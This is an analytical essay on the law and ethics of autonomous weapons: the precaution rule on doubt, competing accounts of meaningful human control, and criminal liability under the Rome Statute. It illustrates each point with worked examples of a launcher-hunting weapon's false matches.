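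Sari answers that the rule on doubt prescribes what to do when the information is too weak, whether a person or a machine applies it. A weapon that holds its fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level would produce the effect the rule requires. He notes that states disagree about how certain an attacker must be. Norway's manual requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest belief that goes beyond speculation.

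The earlier worked example shows a weakness in Sari's answer. It starts with 5 launchers and 200 trucks, and in that case a match is right 53% of the time, which just meets Norway's standard but falls far short of reasonable certainty. The figure rises to 92% if the commander excludes the main road and drops to zero if the launchers have left.

The weapon's confidence score for a given truck would be the same in all three cases, because the score depends on how closely the truck resembles a launcher. The legal question is how likely the vehicle is to be a launcher, which also depends on how many launchers and trucks are around. A fixed confidence threshold can implement the rule on doubt only if someone sets it using current knowledge of the traffic. That knowledge is more likely to come from the commander's staff than from the weapon.

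Sari thinks that if humans can feasibly do part of the verification, and would do it more reliably than a machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. He would allow a machine to perform all four parts only if it is capable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. Few weapons now in use would meet those conditions outside simple surroundings.

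### Launchers, a surrendering crew and a bus

Whether the launcher order is lawful depends heavily on the traffic. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if a weapon is activated against military vehicles when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. With 200 trucks and four expected wrong strikes, the order clearly fails that test. It would probably fail the American test too, because a weapon that is wrong almost half the time is not reliable.

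With the main road excluded, the tests may give different answers. Twenty trucks remain, each with a 2% chance of a false match, so a mission that completes its search has about a 33% chance of at least one wrong strike. A commander applying the American test might accept that risk in order to destroy 4.5 launchers on average. The risk would be much harder to reconcile with a requirement that every possible strike be lawful.

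The surrendering crew is a harder case, because no check before launch can show whether soldiers will later surrender. The launcher beside them remains a military objective, and the proportionality rule does not cover harm to the crew because they are not civilians. But attackers may not target people who have surrendered, and a human who saw them could hold fire until they had moved away.

Better sensors would solve only part of this problem. The ICRC says states have no single agreed sign of surrender. Some treat a white flag as surrender, others as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may look much the same to sensors as one about to raise it. The ICRC uses these examples to argue against weapons aimed at people, but they apply equally to a weapon that targets launchers and is meant to spare the crew.

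The commander can still judge in advance how likely a surrender is. A launcher crew 50 km behind the front has nobody nearby to surrender to, but a crew might well surrender if the commander's own infantry is approaching. Under the ICRC's approach, the commander has to allow for the second situation as a foreseeable change, perhaps by ending the search before the infantry arrives. Under Sari's approach, the final check still has to be made after launch, so a weapon that cannot recognise surrender would need a human to make that check or an instruction to break off when people are close to the launcher.

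The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. Suppose reconnaissance shows a bus carrying soldiers toward the front at 10:00. The commander sends a weapon to search the road for buses of that model for an hour. The soldiers get off at 10:20, and at 10:40 the weapon finds the bus full of civilians.

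Every sensor reading fits the profile, but the bus stopped being a military objective 20 minutes earlier. Nobody could have classified "buses of this model" as lawful targets in advance, because a particular bus becomes one only through its use at the time. On Sari's analysis, the weapon would have to determine who was on board, which it cannot do with a profile based on the shape and heat of a bus. The weapon also fails the American test, because it cannot reliably tell a bus carrying soldiers from any other.

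A tank or a military radar usually keeps its legal status between activation and strike. This is the main legal reason for confining autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, a limit that the ICRC wants in a treaty. Such targets are also easier to tell apart from civilian objects. According to the ICRC, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that recognises a type of enemy submarine, but a weapon that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers could strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

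The limit would restrict an attacker little where the target cannot move. A human can verify and preselect a hotel full of troops, for example, because it stays in place. The limit would be much more restrictive against an enemy who fights from ordinary pickup trucks, since a commander could no longer send a weapon to find them by type. But mistaken strikes on civilians are also most likely when the targets are such trucks.

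Even if a weapon is restricted to military objectives by nature, the other legal checks still have to be made. The launcher beside the farmhouse is a military objective by nature, but somebody still has to decide whether destroying it is worth the expected deaths of the six people in the house.

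## Is setting limits in advance enough to count as control?

A commander might complete every legal check before launch but be unable to communicate with the weapon afterwards. Some writers think this commander controls the weapon through the limits set in the order. Others think control ends at launch unless somebody can still intervene.

Much of this dispute concerns *meaningful human control*, a phrase Moyes introduced for Article 36 in 2013 when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes the phrase as central to the debate, although critics often find it vague and impractical. Negotiators in Geneva now speak of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Wood regards as a later version of the same idea.

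In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for the Geneva talks, Roff and Moyes start from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. They also assume that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation, is not really exercising control.

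Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS paper *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) illustrates the second premise with a person who presses a button each time a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, so the person fires every shot but knows nothing about the targets. Approving every strike is therefore not sufficient for control, though the two sides disagree about whether it is necessary.

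They also disagree about what the concept adds to the law. Horowitz and Scharre describe one school that treats meaningful human control as a way to ensure that weapons comply with existing law. Another school treats it as an extra requirement, so that an attack could satisfy every existing rule and still be impermissible.

### Wood's thermostat

Wood argues that a person who sets an office thermostat to 72°F (22°C) still controls the temperature, even though the thermostat turns the heating and cooling on and off all day without further input. Wood's reason is that the device carries out that person's choice.

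Wood then considers a harder case, a more advanced thermostat that senses how warm its user feels and can be adjusted only early in the morning. One day the user wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood thinks the thermostat was under control throughout and the user was at fault for forgetting the colleague when setting it. By the same reasoning, a commander who forgets that families are fleeing along a road controls the weapon but uses it badly.

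The comparison is limited because a thermostat measures what its user cares about, while a weapon has to infer from heat and shape that something is a rocket launcher. The colleague can also put on a coat or complain, but people in a truck that fits the launcher profile probably don't know the weapon is there.

Wood also borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where humans define the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", where the weapon executes them. A commander who orders strikes on launchers in a certain area for two hours is in the policy loop, even if nobody is in the firing loop. Wood considers this enough for control if the commander's choices shape the strikes in ways the commander can foresee. Ekelhof similarly argues that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, but warns that autonomous technology could reduce that control.

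A weapon used in this way is what Wood calls a "will-extending" system. For example, a combatant might want to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and send a weapon that can do so. Every armoured vehicle it destroys is then one the combatant wanted to destroy. Wood compares a combatant whose weapon hits a bulldozer by mistake to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. The soldier controls the grenade even though they can't direct each fragment.

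Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading", in which people hand their judgement over to a machine. The main example is software that recommends targets. An analyst who approves whatever it recommends has handed over the decision, even though a human formally makes it every time. Wood thinks the order of events matters, because the user of an autonomous weapon has to consider targets, bystanders and limits before launch, whereas the analyst starts from the machine's suggestion.

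However, a commander can hand over judgement before launch, for instance by accepting the manufacturer's target profile without asking what else fits it. Wood's argument doesn't cover that commander, because it applies only to users who understand the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee its effects and to know how to limit them. Wood also excludes weapons that learn during a mission and expects responsible users to set narrow limits on area and time.

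In another of Wood's examples, someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where the bullets land, and is simply using it with gross negligence. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement of foresight. If Wood is right, a commander who releases a poorly understood weapon over a city also has control, and the concept does little to distinguish careful orders from reckless ones.

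The disagreement is therefore partly about what the commander controls. Wood accepts that people can control a tool without controlling its outcomes, but effective control, in the practical sense, concerns outcomes. Wood may be right that the launcher-hunting weapon is the commander's instrument, but the commander may still have little effective control over which vehicles it destroys.

### Signing an authorisation in advance

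Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a more careful way to set the limits, based on the advance care directive. Patients use these directives to state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" before sending a system on a mission where no human can intervene, or one that is too fast for a human to follow or so slow that attention would lapse.

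The commander would first rehearse the mission in simulations with lawyers, technical specialists and operational experts. They would slow down fast engagements to examine each decision, and speed up long, uneventful ones. The directive would then set out:

- what the system can do and in what conditions it works
- which missions the commander authorises
- the commander's goals and tolerance for risk
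- who is responsible for which functions
- what records the system must keep for review afterwards.

A rehearsal of the rocket-launcher order might show that the software mistakes trucks carrying drainage pipes for launchers. The commander could then exclude the road those trucks use, or refuse to sign. The process would also leave evidence of what the commander knew. Devitt argues that commanders who receive only partial information, chosen to suit somebody's agenda, don't decide freely enough to be morally responsible for the decision.

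Devitt reports a wealth of evidence that advance care directives in medicine have failed to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life. But Devitt also points out that designers can restrict a machine to functions that people are able to plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

Despite this reply, the two cases differ in an important way. When something unforeseen happens to a patient, relatives and doctors can read the directive and work out what the patient would have wanted, but nobody can interpret the directive of a weapon that is beyond reach. Devitt claims only that autonomous weapons should have a directive when their use is justified, not that a directive makes any particular attack acceptable.

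### Control over individual attacks

Human Rights Watch demands human control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations", in its 2016 memorandum *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*. It concludes that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee this. Its reasons include the difficulty of punishing anyone for a machine's unlawful strike, which a later section covers.

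Human Rights Watch argues that empathy can restrain killing only if humans control whom to target and when to fire. An operator who sees a launcher crew with raised hands may hold fire, but a commander who set the limits two hours earlier could not have seen the crew surrender. Human Rights Watch also argues that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity because a machine can't understand the value of a life, an objection that more accurate sensors would not answer.

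Wood argues that the machine decides nothing and only runs a process that a human started. On this view, a human has decided to kill without knowing whom. That is also true of much artillery fire, so anyone who accepts artillery needs another reason to object to these weapons. One possible reason is that a gunner at least chooses the place and time.

Human Rights Watch also looks for precedents in treaties on mines. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but allows mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. This distinction supports requiring human control at the moment of the strike.

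A 1907 Hague convention on naval mines is an older and more ambiguous precedent. It prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Human Rights Watch infers that governments considered such mines too dangerous without human control. But the rule let a mine drift uncontrolled for up to an hour, so governments accepted a time limit set in advance as a partial substitute for control.

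Article 36 also wants control over individual attacks, but this need not mean approving every strike. The user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, where or when, so Article 36 wants limits on area and time that are tight enough for the commander's information to stay valid until the last strike. It would require a person to make a new legal judgment before a weapon moves from one attack to the next, and it opposes treating distinct military objectives, such as launchers from unrelated units, as a single objective.

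Heather Roff, who developed the concept with Moyes, supports this reading in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024). She insists that meaningful human control consists of processes and rules that humans create and govern, and that it has never meant physical control, such as a human pulling the trigger for every shot. She says Moyes focused on the individual attack to limit autonomous systems in time and space. If she is right, Article 36 is much closer to Wood than the slogan suggests. Both accept limits set in advance, but Article 36 insists that one human decision must not cover many separate attacks.

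### Would the demand ban missile defences?

Wood calls the demand for control over individual attacks a "ban in disguise". Few people object to defensive guns such as the Phalanx, but the demand could rule them out because they fire at each incoming missile without separate approval. It could also rule out a weapon that releases several warheads at different targets, if each warhead's strike counted as an attack. Horowitz and Scharre found that at least 30 countries had supervised defences against missiles, rockets or aircraft, and consider any definition that outlaws such widely accepted weapons impractical.

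Defenders of stricter control answer that these weapons face few civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept supervision with a power of veto for defences such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, because these systems target incoming shells and missiles (*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, 2021). Article 36 likewise thinks a ship's missile defence might allow effective control, since the setting is comparatively predictable. The argument from dignity also has little force here, because these weapons don't select people to kill.

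On this view, Wood is partly right. If a gun may fire at missiles without separate approval, a narrow target type and a suitable setting can sometimes replace approval of each strike, but it doesn't follow that they can replace supervision. Wood says that missile defences often need nobody watching, but the ones that Horowitz and Scharre counted have an operator who can switch them off, so they are a poor precedent for a weapon that nobody can reach. The Patriot accidents also show that even a missile defence may encounter objects it should not attack.

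### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain why a human presence can be inadequate. Someone may be able to press a button but lack the information, options or psychological capacity to respond properly. They build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people control what they do if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

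- **Tracking:** the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** people can always trace the outcome back to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system. In the fuller wording that Wood quotes, that human must have a proper moral understanding of what the system does.

The Harpy tracks whether a radar is still transmitting, but not whether the enemy has moved it next to a school. The launcher-hunting weapon doesn't respond to a crew's surrender, although the surrender gives the weapon's commander a decisive reason not to strike.

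If neither the designers nor the commander knew that the software mistook the trucks carrying drainage pipes for launchers, nobody understood that the order would kill the drivers. Tracing would therefore fail, even though the commander's name was on the order. A rehearsal of the kind Devitt proposes could help, but only if it included such trucks.

Wood says that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons will fail the tracking condition, because they can't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to morally relevant changes around them. Wood objects that international law doesn't require a *weapon* to respond to reasons. A rifle doesn't respond to reasons, and if a gust of wind were enough to remove a soldier's control over it, soldiers would lack control whenever it was windy.

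This is a good objection to demanding moral reasoning from the weapon itself, but a less convincing defence of long searches. A commander's reasons for striking can change far more in two hours than a soldier's do while a bullet is in the air. The tracking condition is more plausible if it applies to the commander and the weapon together. The commander could then satisfy most of it before a very short mission, but a long mission would require a working link to the weapon or reliable conditions for breaking off the attack.

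### Accounts that vary with the situation

Horowitz and Scharre propose three components of meaningful human control:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to use it properly.

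Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter 2014 proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which would have required a commander to have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. They reply that soldiers have fought without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a catapult's stone once it is in the air. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, but still exercises control by using their information to judge that engagement.

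These precedents only partly fit an order to attack a type of target. The catapult crew chooses a place and the pilot chooses an aircraft, but the commander looking for launchers chooses neither a place nor a particular launcher. Horowitz and Scharre require "sufficient information", but they do not specify how much a commander must know about the type and the area to make up for not knowing which individual target the weapon will attack.

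Amoroso and Tamburrini start from three jobs that they think humans must keep. Humans must be able to stop a weapon that is about to cause unlawful harm, they must remain criminally responsible for its use, and they must make the decisions that affect people's lives and property. The two writers then rank control on five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the human does | What the program does |
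|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Selects nothing |
| 2 | Chooses among suggested targets | Suggests alternatives |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target before the attack | Selects the target |
| 4 | Supervises and can abort | Selects and attacks |
| 5 | Sets the mission goals beforehand | Selects and attacks without further human involvement |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. Governments could agree on exceptions as if-then rules based on the target, the setting and the weapon's capabilities. For instance, they might allow level 4 for defences against missiles, and level 3 for attacks on people or crewed targets in deserts or on the high seas if no civilians are present. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would generally be a reason for stricter control.

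Amoroso and Tamburrini call limits set in advance "boxed autonomy". They consider it insufficient unless the area and time are so tight that people can reliably trace the targeting decisions to a human. A salvo of missiles at a particular line of tanks meets this condition, because a human has chosen that line. A Brimstone missile that searches a "kill box" for targets does not, although they call it a borderline case. The missile can't loiter, so its operator must already believe the box contains targets.

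The history of the Brimstone missile gives some support to the view that setting limits in advance is not enough. An earlier version that worked only in autonomous mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force sought a modification that let a human select the target with a laser. This evidence is useful because it comes from a user of the weapon rather than a campaigner. But it concerns one conflict, and the same force might have accepted the original missile against tanks in an empty desert.

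Their main argument for a strict default is uncertainty. They discuss a test by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome if two things are true:

- There is an order that would bring the outcome about in all relevantly similar situations.
- Without that order, the outcome would not occur in those situations.

The rocket-launcher order, for example, can't lead to strikes on launchers that have already left. A commander who doesn't know whether they have left can't be confident of controlling the outcome, however precise the order. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this confidence falls as the commander knows less about the battlefield.

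The weakness of their proposal is that every exception requires governments to agree. Until governments agreed on an exception for missile defences, the default would cover the Phalanx too. Wood's objection would then apply again, though less strongly, because governments could remove the problem by negotiating.

### A radar at sea and vehicles in a city

Two example orders show how much these views differ in practice. In both, nobody can reach the weapon after launch. The narrow order is to search 25 square kilometres of open sea for ten minutes and make one strike on a certain type of naval air-defence radar. The broad order is to search a 100-square-kilometre city for a day and strike any military vehicle. The verdicts in the table are inferences from each view.

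| View | Radar at sea, ten minutes | Any military vehicle, a city, one day |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | Control, if the commander understands the weapon | Probably no control, because nobody can foresee the results, although the gun example suggests control used recklessly |
| Devitt | A directive could cover most of what might happen | There are too many situations to rehearse |
| Article 36 | Probably enough control for a single attack | Not enough, because one decision covers many attacks |
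| Human Rights Watch | Not enough, because the weapon selects the ship | Not enough |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Possibly enough, if almost nothing relevant can change | Fails tracking and probably tracing |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough, with training and recent information | Not enough information to ensure lawful strikes |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Enough only if the limits are tight enough to trace the choice of ship to a human | Not enough |

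On almost every view, the broad order does not give enough control. Using the same one-kilometre squares and ten-minute periods as before, the broad order covers 14,400 combinations of place and time, while the narrow order covers 25. If the weapon examined 50,000 civilian vehicles during the day and mistook only one in 10,000 for a military vehicle, it would still make five false matches on average. The target type is also too wide because it includes military ambulances, which the law protects.

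With the narrow order, the commander can predict the result almost as well as with a preselected target. The weapon will probably hit either a hostile warship that is transmitting or nothing. The main danger is that it hits a neutral navy's ship carrying the same type of radar, and a recent survey of the area would reduce that risk. If two hostile warships are present, the commander doesn't know which one the weapon will hit. Human Rights Watch would object to that, but a commander who would accept either ship as the target loses little effective control.

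The narrow order depends heavily on its time limit. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 6 km in ten minutes, so a survey just before launch can identify nearly every ship that could enter the area. In nine hours, the longest flight time reported for the Harpy NG, the same ship could cover more than 300 km. The commander would then rely on a forecast of shipping across a whole region.

The rocket-launcher order lies between these two. Wood would probably accept it with the main road excluded and fresh information about the remaining traffic, and Horowitz and Scharre might too. Article 36's answer would depend partly on whether the launchers formed a single objective. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a human to choose each target, because the weapon loiters for two hours in an area where civilians live. The commander could address some of their concern by waiting until a scout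 reports launchers in one valley and then sending the weapon there for ten minutes. The weapon would still choose which launcher to strike, but the situation would have much less time to change before it did.

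## Who is responsible when the weapon follows its instructions and hits the wrong target?

Suppose the launcher-hunting weapon stays within its limits but mistakes a civilian truck for a launcher, destroying the truck and killing its driver. Nobody wanted this strike, and the mistake alone doesn't make anyone a criminal. A prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person committed a crime with the state of mind it requires.

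Such a case against a commander can rest on direct liability, for ordering or launching the attack, or on command responsibility, for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Courts have applied both to shelling, militia violence and prison camps. But Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, found that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or any other AI-enabled targeting system.

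### What the commander must have intended or known

The obvious charge is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. This is a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 30 requires intent and knowledge for most crimes. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

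ICC judges interpret that awareness to mean near certainty. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, quote the 2014 judgment on the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, which requires that the accused find it "nigh on impossible" to imagine that the result will not follow. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court declined to extend liability to people who merely foresee a risk and accept it.

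An honest mistake is therefore not usually a war crime. Kevin Jon Heller, the legal scholar to whom Bo is replying, gives the example of a soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle believing that it is an enemy tank. The soldier meant to destroy the vehicle but not to attack civilians. Carelessness is usually not a war crime either, because a careless commander neither wants nor expects the result. Coco (2026) notes in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that this high threshold is deliberate.

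People can also make false matches. In October 2015, an American gunship crew in Kunduz, Afghanistan, was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates led to an open field, so the crew picked a nearby building that seemed to fit the description. It was a hospital, and the attack killed at least 42 people. The U.S. military disciplined 16 people administratively but concluded that no one had committed a war crime, because those involved had not known they were attacking a hospital.

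The law is less settled on recklessness, which means going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that recklessness was enough for the war crime of making civilians the object of attack. It followed an ICRC commentary that describes a reckless person as someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen.

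Coco imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. The weapon then destroys a school. Coco thinks the general could be guilty under the Yugoslav tribunal's standard. Under Article 30, a prosecutor would have to show that the general was practically certain of such a result.

The figures from the earlier worked example help show how much the two standards differ. The weapon mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for launchers and completes its search. The verdicts in the table are inferences from the two standards.

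| What the commander knew | Chance of at least one wrong strike | ICC's general standard | Yugoslav tribunal's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error rate, and that 200 trucks were in the area | 98% | Arguably met | Probably met |
| The error rate, and that 20 trucks remained after excluding the main road | 33% | Not met | Depends on whether the risk was justified |
| Neither the error rate nor the traffic | Unknown to the commander | Not met | Not met, unless the commander was aware of a serious risk anyway |

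Even the commander in the first row might escape conviction at the ICC. Buchan and Tsagourias think it is enough for a commander to be aware that civilian deaths will occur in the ordinary course of events. But Bo cites an earlier decision in the Katanga case for the view that war crimes of this kind require direct intent. On that reading, this commander would lack the required intent, because the aim was to hit launchers, not civilians.

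The defence could also argue that the strike was not the commander's act. Bo reports Paola Gaeta's view that when a system failure causes a prohibited attack, it is unclear whether the attack counts as the commander's act. This argument is weaker when the weapon has followed its instructions, because the commander chose to activate it and it did what its profile and limits allowed. Coco likens deliberately committing a crime with an autonomous weapon to pulling a trigger.

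Some lawyers would instead treat the weapon as an innocent agent, like a person whom a criminal tricks into committing a crime. Coco objects that the weapon is not a person, but adds that the choice between the two theories makes little practical difference, since the human is guilty as a perpetrator under either.

An operator supervising the weapon may be at greater legal risk than the commander. Coco argues that people with a duty to stop a system may be guilty by omission if they realise it is causing unlawful harm and deliberately do nothing. If the operator sees drainage pipes on the truck and lets the strike go ahead, the mistake is no longer honest. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the operator recognised the truck in time and had a working abort command. Bo expects more cases about omissions as the human role shifts towards supervision.

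### Command responsibility and its test of control

Command responsibility lowers the mental threshold but adds other requirements. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of war crimes if three things are true:

- Forces under the commander's effective control committed the crimes.
- The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to do so.
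- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control, although judges disagree about what this adds.

The test of control comes largely from the Čelebići case, named after a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured detainees. In its 1998 and 2001 judgments, the Yugoslav tribunal looked for the material ability to prevent or punish crimes and did not insist on formal rank. It convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, although it had no document appointing him. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had influence in the area but no command over the camp.

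The Čelebići judges set a more lenient standard of knowledge for superiors than the Rome Statute does. They required that the superior had access to information that would have given notice of the crimes. In 2009, ICC judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba read the words "should have known" in Article 28 of the statute as a duty to find out what one's troops are doing, so a commander can be guilty through negligence.

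Bemba's fighters murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The trial judges convicted him in 2016. They listed signs that a commander has effective control over subordinates, including the power to issue orders and have them obeyed, to discipline or replace fighters, and to send forces into combat or withdraw them. Subordinates ignoring orders or a malfunctioning chain of command could indicate a lack of control.

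The appeal judges acquitted Bemba in 2018 without rejecting this test of control. They found that the trial judges had misjudged whether he took reasonable measures, partly by not allowing enough for the difficulties of commanding troops in another country. A commander who loses contact with the people operating a distant weapon could make a similar argument.

### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

If an autonomous weapon counted as a subordinate, its commander could be guilty under the negligence standard of Article 28. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that autonomous cyber weapons can count as subordinates because, like soldiers, they make their own decisions within an organised system of command.

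They give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. Stuxnet searched for particular models of industrial controller, so it worked from something like a target type. Its operators could not communicate with it because the plant's network had no connection to the internet. Nobody deployed it in an armed conflict, but it resembles a launcher-hunting weapon that its operators cannot contact.

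Buchan and Tsagourias argue that most of the signs of control in the Bemba judgment also fit a cyber weapon. A commander can direct, monitor, replace or withdraw it. If a weapon selects targets that the commander did not specify but that belong to the type the commander ordered, they place those choices within the commander's framework of command, although they accept that the *degree* of effective control may be in doubt.

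The less a commander can do after launch, the harder it is to prove effective control, so commanders might reduce their risk of conviction by choosing a weapon without a radio link. Buchan and Tsagourias reply in part that the duty to control continues after launch, and that reasonable commanders would not use a weapon where they cannot control it or reliably predict what it will do.

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison between autonomous weapons and soldiers. Commanders also replace, withdraw and restrict ordinary weapons such as missiles, and this does not make those weapons subordinates. Several of the Bemba factors, such as promotion, discipline and ideology, make sense only for people. Training assumes that soldiers have common sense and a basic morality, and the threat of punishment can deter them when training fails, but a weapon lacks these qualities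 and cannot be deterred.

Spadaro also objects that command responsibility requires a complete crime by a subordinate whom a court could punish. A machine can't commit a crime because it can't form criminal intent. Coco makes the same point and regards even highly autonomous weapons as tools.

Buchan and Tsagourias think a wrongful act is enough to make a commander responsible for failing to prevent it, whatever the state of mind behind the act. If a soldier with a mental impairment kills civilians, they argue, the commander can still be responsible for failing to prevent the killing even though the soldier is not guilty.

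This answer would change the law more than it first appears. On the usual view, a soldier who honestly mistakes a truck for a launcher commits no crime, so the soldier's superior has no crime to answer for. If the same mistake by a weapon counted as a crime, either commanders would face stricter rules for machines than for soldiers, or judges would have to hold superiors responsible for soldiers' honest mistakes too. Either change may be desirable, but courts have not clearly adopted either one.

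Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, go further and propose treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". They write mainly about software that recommends targets. They would apply the "should have known" standard to everyone with enough authority over the system, which could include developers and procurement officers. But Buchan and Tsagourias exclude manufacturers and nearly all programmers because these people do not control how a force uses the weapon.

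### The doctrine as a model for controlling weapons

A weapon doesn't have to be a subordinate for the doctrine to be useful. Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, a 2021 article by a U.S. Army lawyer, uses it to define meaningful human control. Commanders are responsible for a whole operation even though they don't pull every trigger. Miller therefore defines meaningful control as whatever a commander needs in order to exercise responsible command. At a minimum, the commander must be able to:

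- understand what the weapon can and can't do, and explain this to the forces using it
- limit the time and area in which it operates
- investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

Miller applies this to an imaginary tank-hunting weapon that makes slightly more false matches than a human would. The commander could compensate by setting tighter limits on place and time, using roadblocks or, in towns, adding human supervision. Miller thinks a commander who fails to take necessary measures could face criminal liability.

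Miller accepts that no commander is liable for an unforeseeable error, but argues that after one accident the commander must investigate or refer the matter to somebody who can. A commander who keeps using the weapon without any correction will struggle to call the next accident unforeseeable.

That is persuasive when the same error happens again. But software that has learned a target profile can fail in many ways. An investigation into a mistaken strike on a truck carrying pipes might reveal nothing about how the software treats trucks carrying ladders, so one weapon could have several accidents, each the first of its kind.

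A commander may also prefer not to investigate. In *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), Kwik models how news of an earlier incident changes a user's state of mind, depending on whether the user investigates it. Kwik finds that users can remain ignorant of the risk even after civilians have died, and that criminal law therefore gives them an incentive to neglect monitoring and checks after battle.

Suppose the weapon reports that it destroyed four launchers. If the commander sends a drone to photograph the wreckage, the photographs may show that all four were trucks, and the commander would then launch the next mission knowing the risk. A commander who accepts the report without checking has a better defence under Article 30. The negligence standard in Article 28 would remove that advantage, but in Spadaro's view it applies only to crimes by human subordinates.

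### When people set the unlawful limits

Command responsibility applies in the usual way if a human subordinate uses the weapon to commit a crime. For example, a captain might change the target type from rocket launchers to any truck on the main road, knowing that refugees are using it. If the weapon follows these instructions and destroys six trucks full of civilians, the captain has intentionally attacked civilians, just as if the unit had used mortars.

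The captain's superior, a colonel, can forbid further launches and have the captain arrested. If the colonel receives reports of burning refugee trucks and neither stops the launches nor refers the matter for investigation, the requirements of Article 28 are met. The test concerns control over the captain, so it doesn't matter whether the colonel could have recalled the weapon in flight. Coco accepts that the doctrine covers cases of this kind, as do Buchan and Tsagourias.

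The case is much weaker if the captain was only careless. If the captain believed the road was empty of civilians, he or she probably committed no war crime, so the colonel has no crime to answer for. The negligence standard applies to what the colonel should have known about the captain's crime, and does not make the captain's carelessness a crime. Spadaro similarly warns that the underlying crime can be difficult to attribute to a weapon's human operators.

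### The four outcomes of the launcher order

The two kinds of liability give different results for the four outcomes of the rocket-launcher order. The table assumes that the commander gave the original order in good faith and that no court treats the weapon as a subordinate.

| Outcome | Direct liability | Command responsibility | Effect of the weapon's obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| It destroys a launcher that nobody knew was there | None if the strike was otherwise lawful | None, because there was no crime | Weakens the case, since the result was what the commander lawfully ordered |
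| It destroys a civilian truck | Possible if the commander knew enough about the risk | Possible if, for example, an operator recognised the truck and let the strike happen | Links the strike to the order but supports a defence of honest mistake |
| It kills a surrendering crew | Possible if the commander knew of the surrender and could have stopped the strike | Possible if an operator saw the surrender and let the strike happen | Weakens the case unless the commander learned of the surrender |
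| It destroys something 2 km outside the area | Unlikely unless the commander knew that the weapon strayed | Possible if a subordinate deliberately removed the boundary | Its disobedience weakens the case |

The first outcome would change if the launcher stood beside an occupied house. A commander who knew that the strike would cause clearly excessive civilian harm would be responsible for it, even if the weapon followed its instructions.

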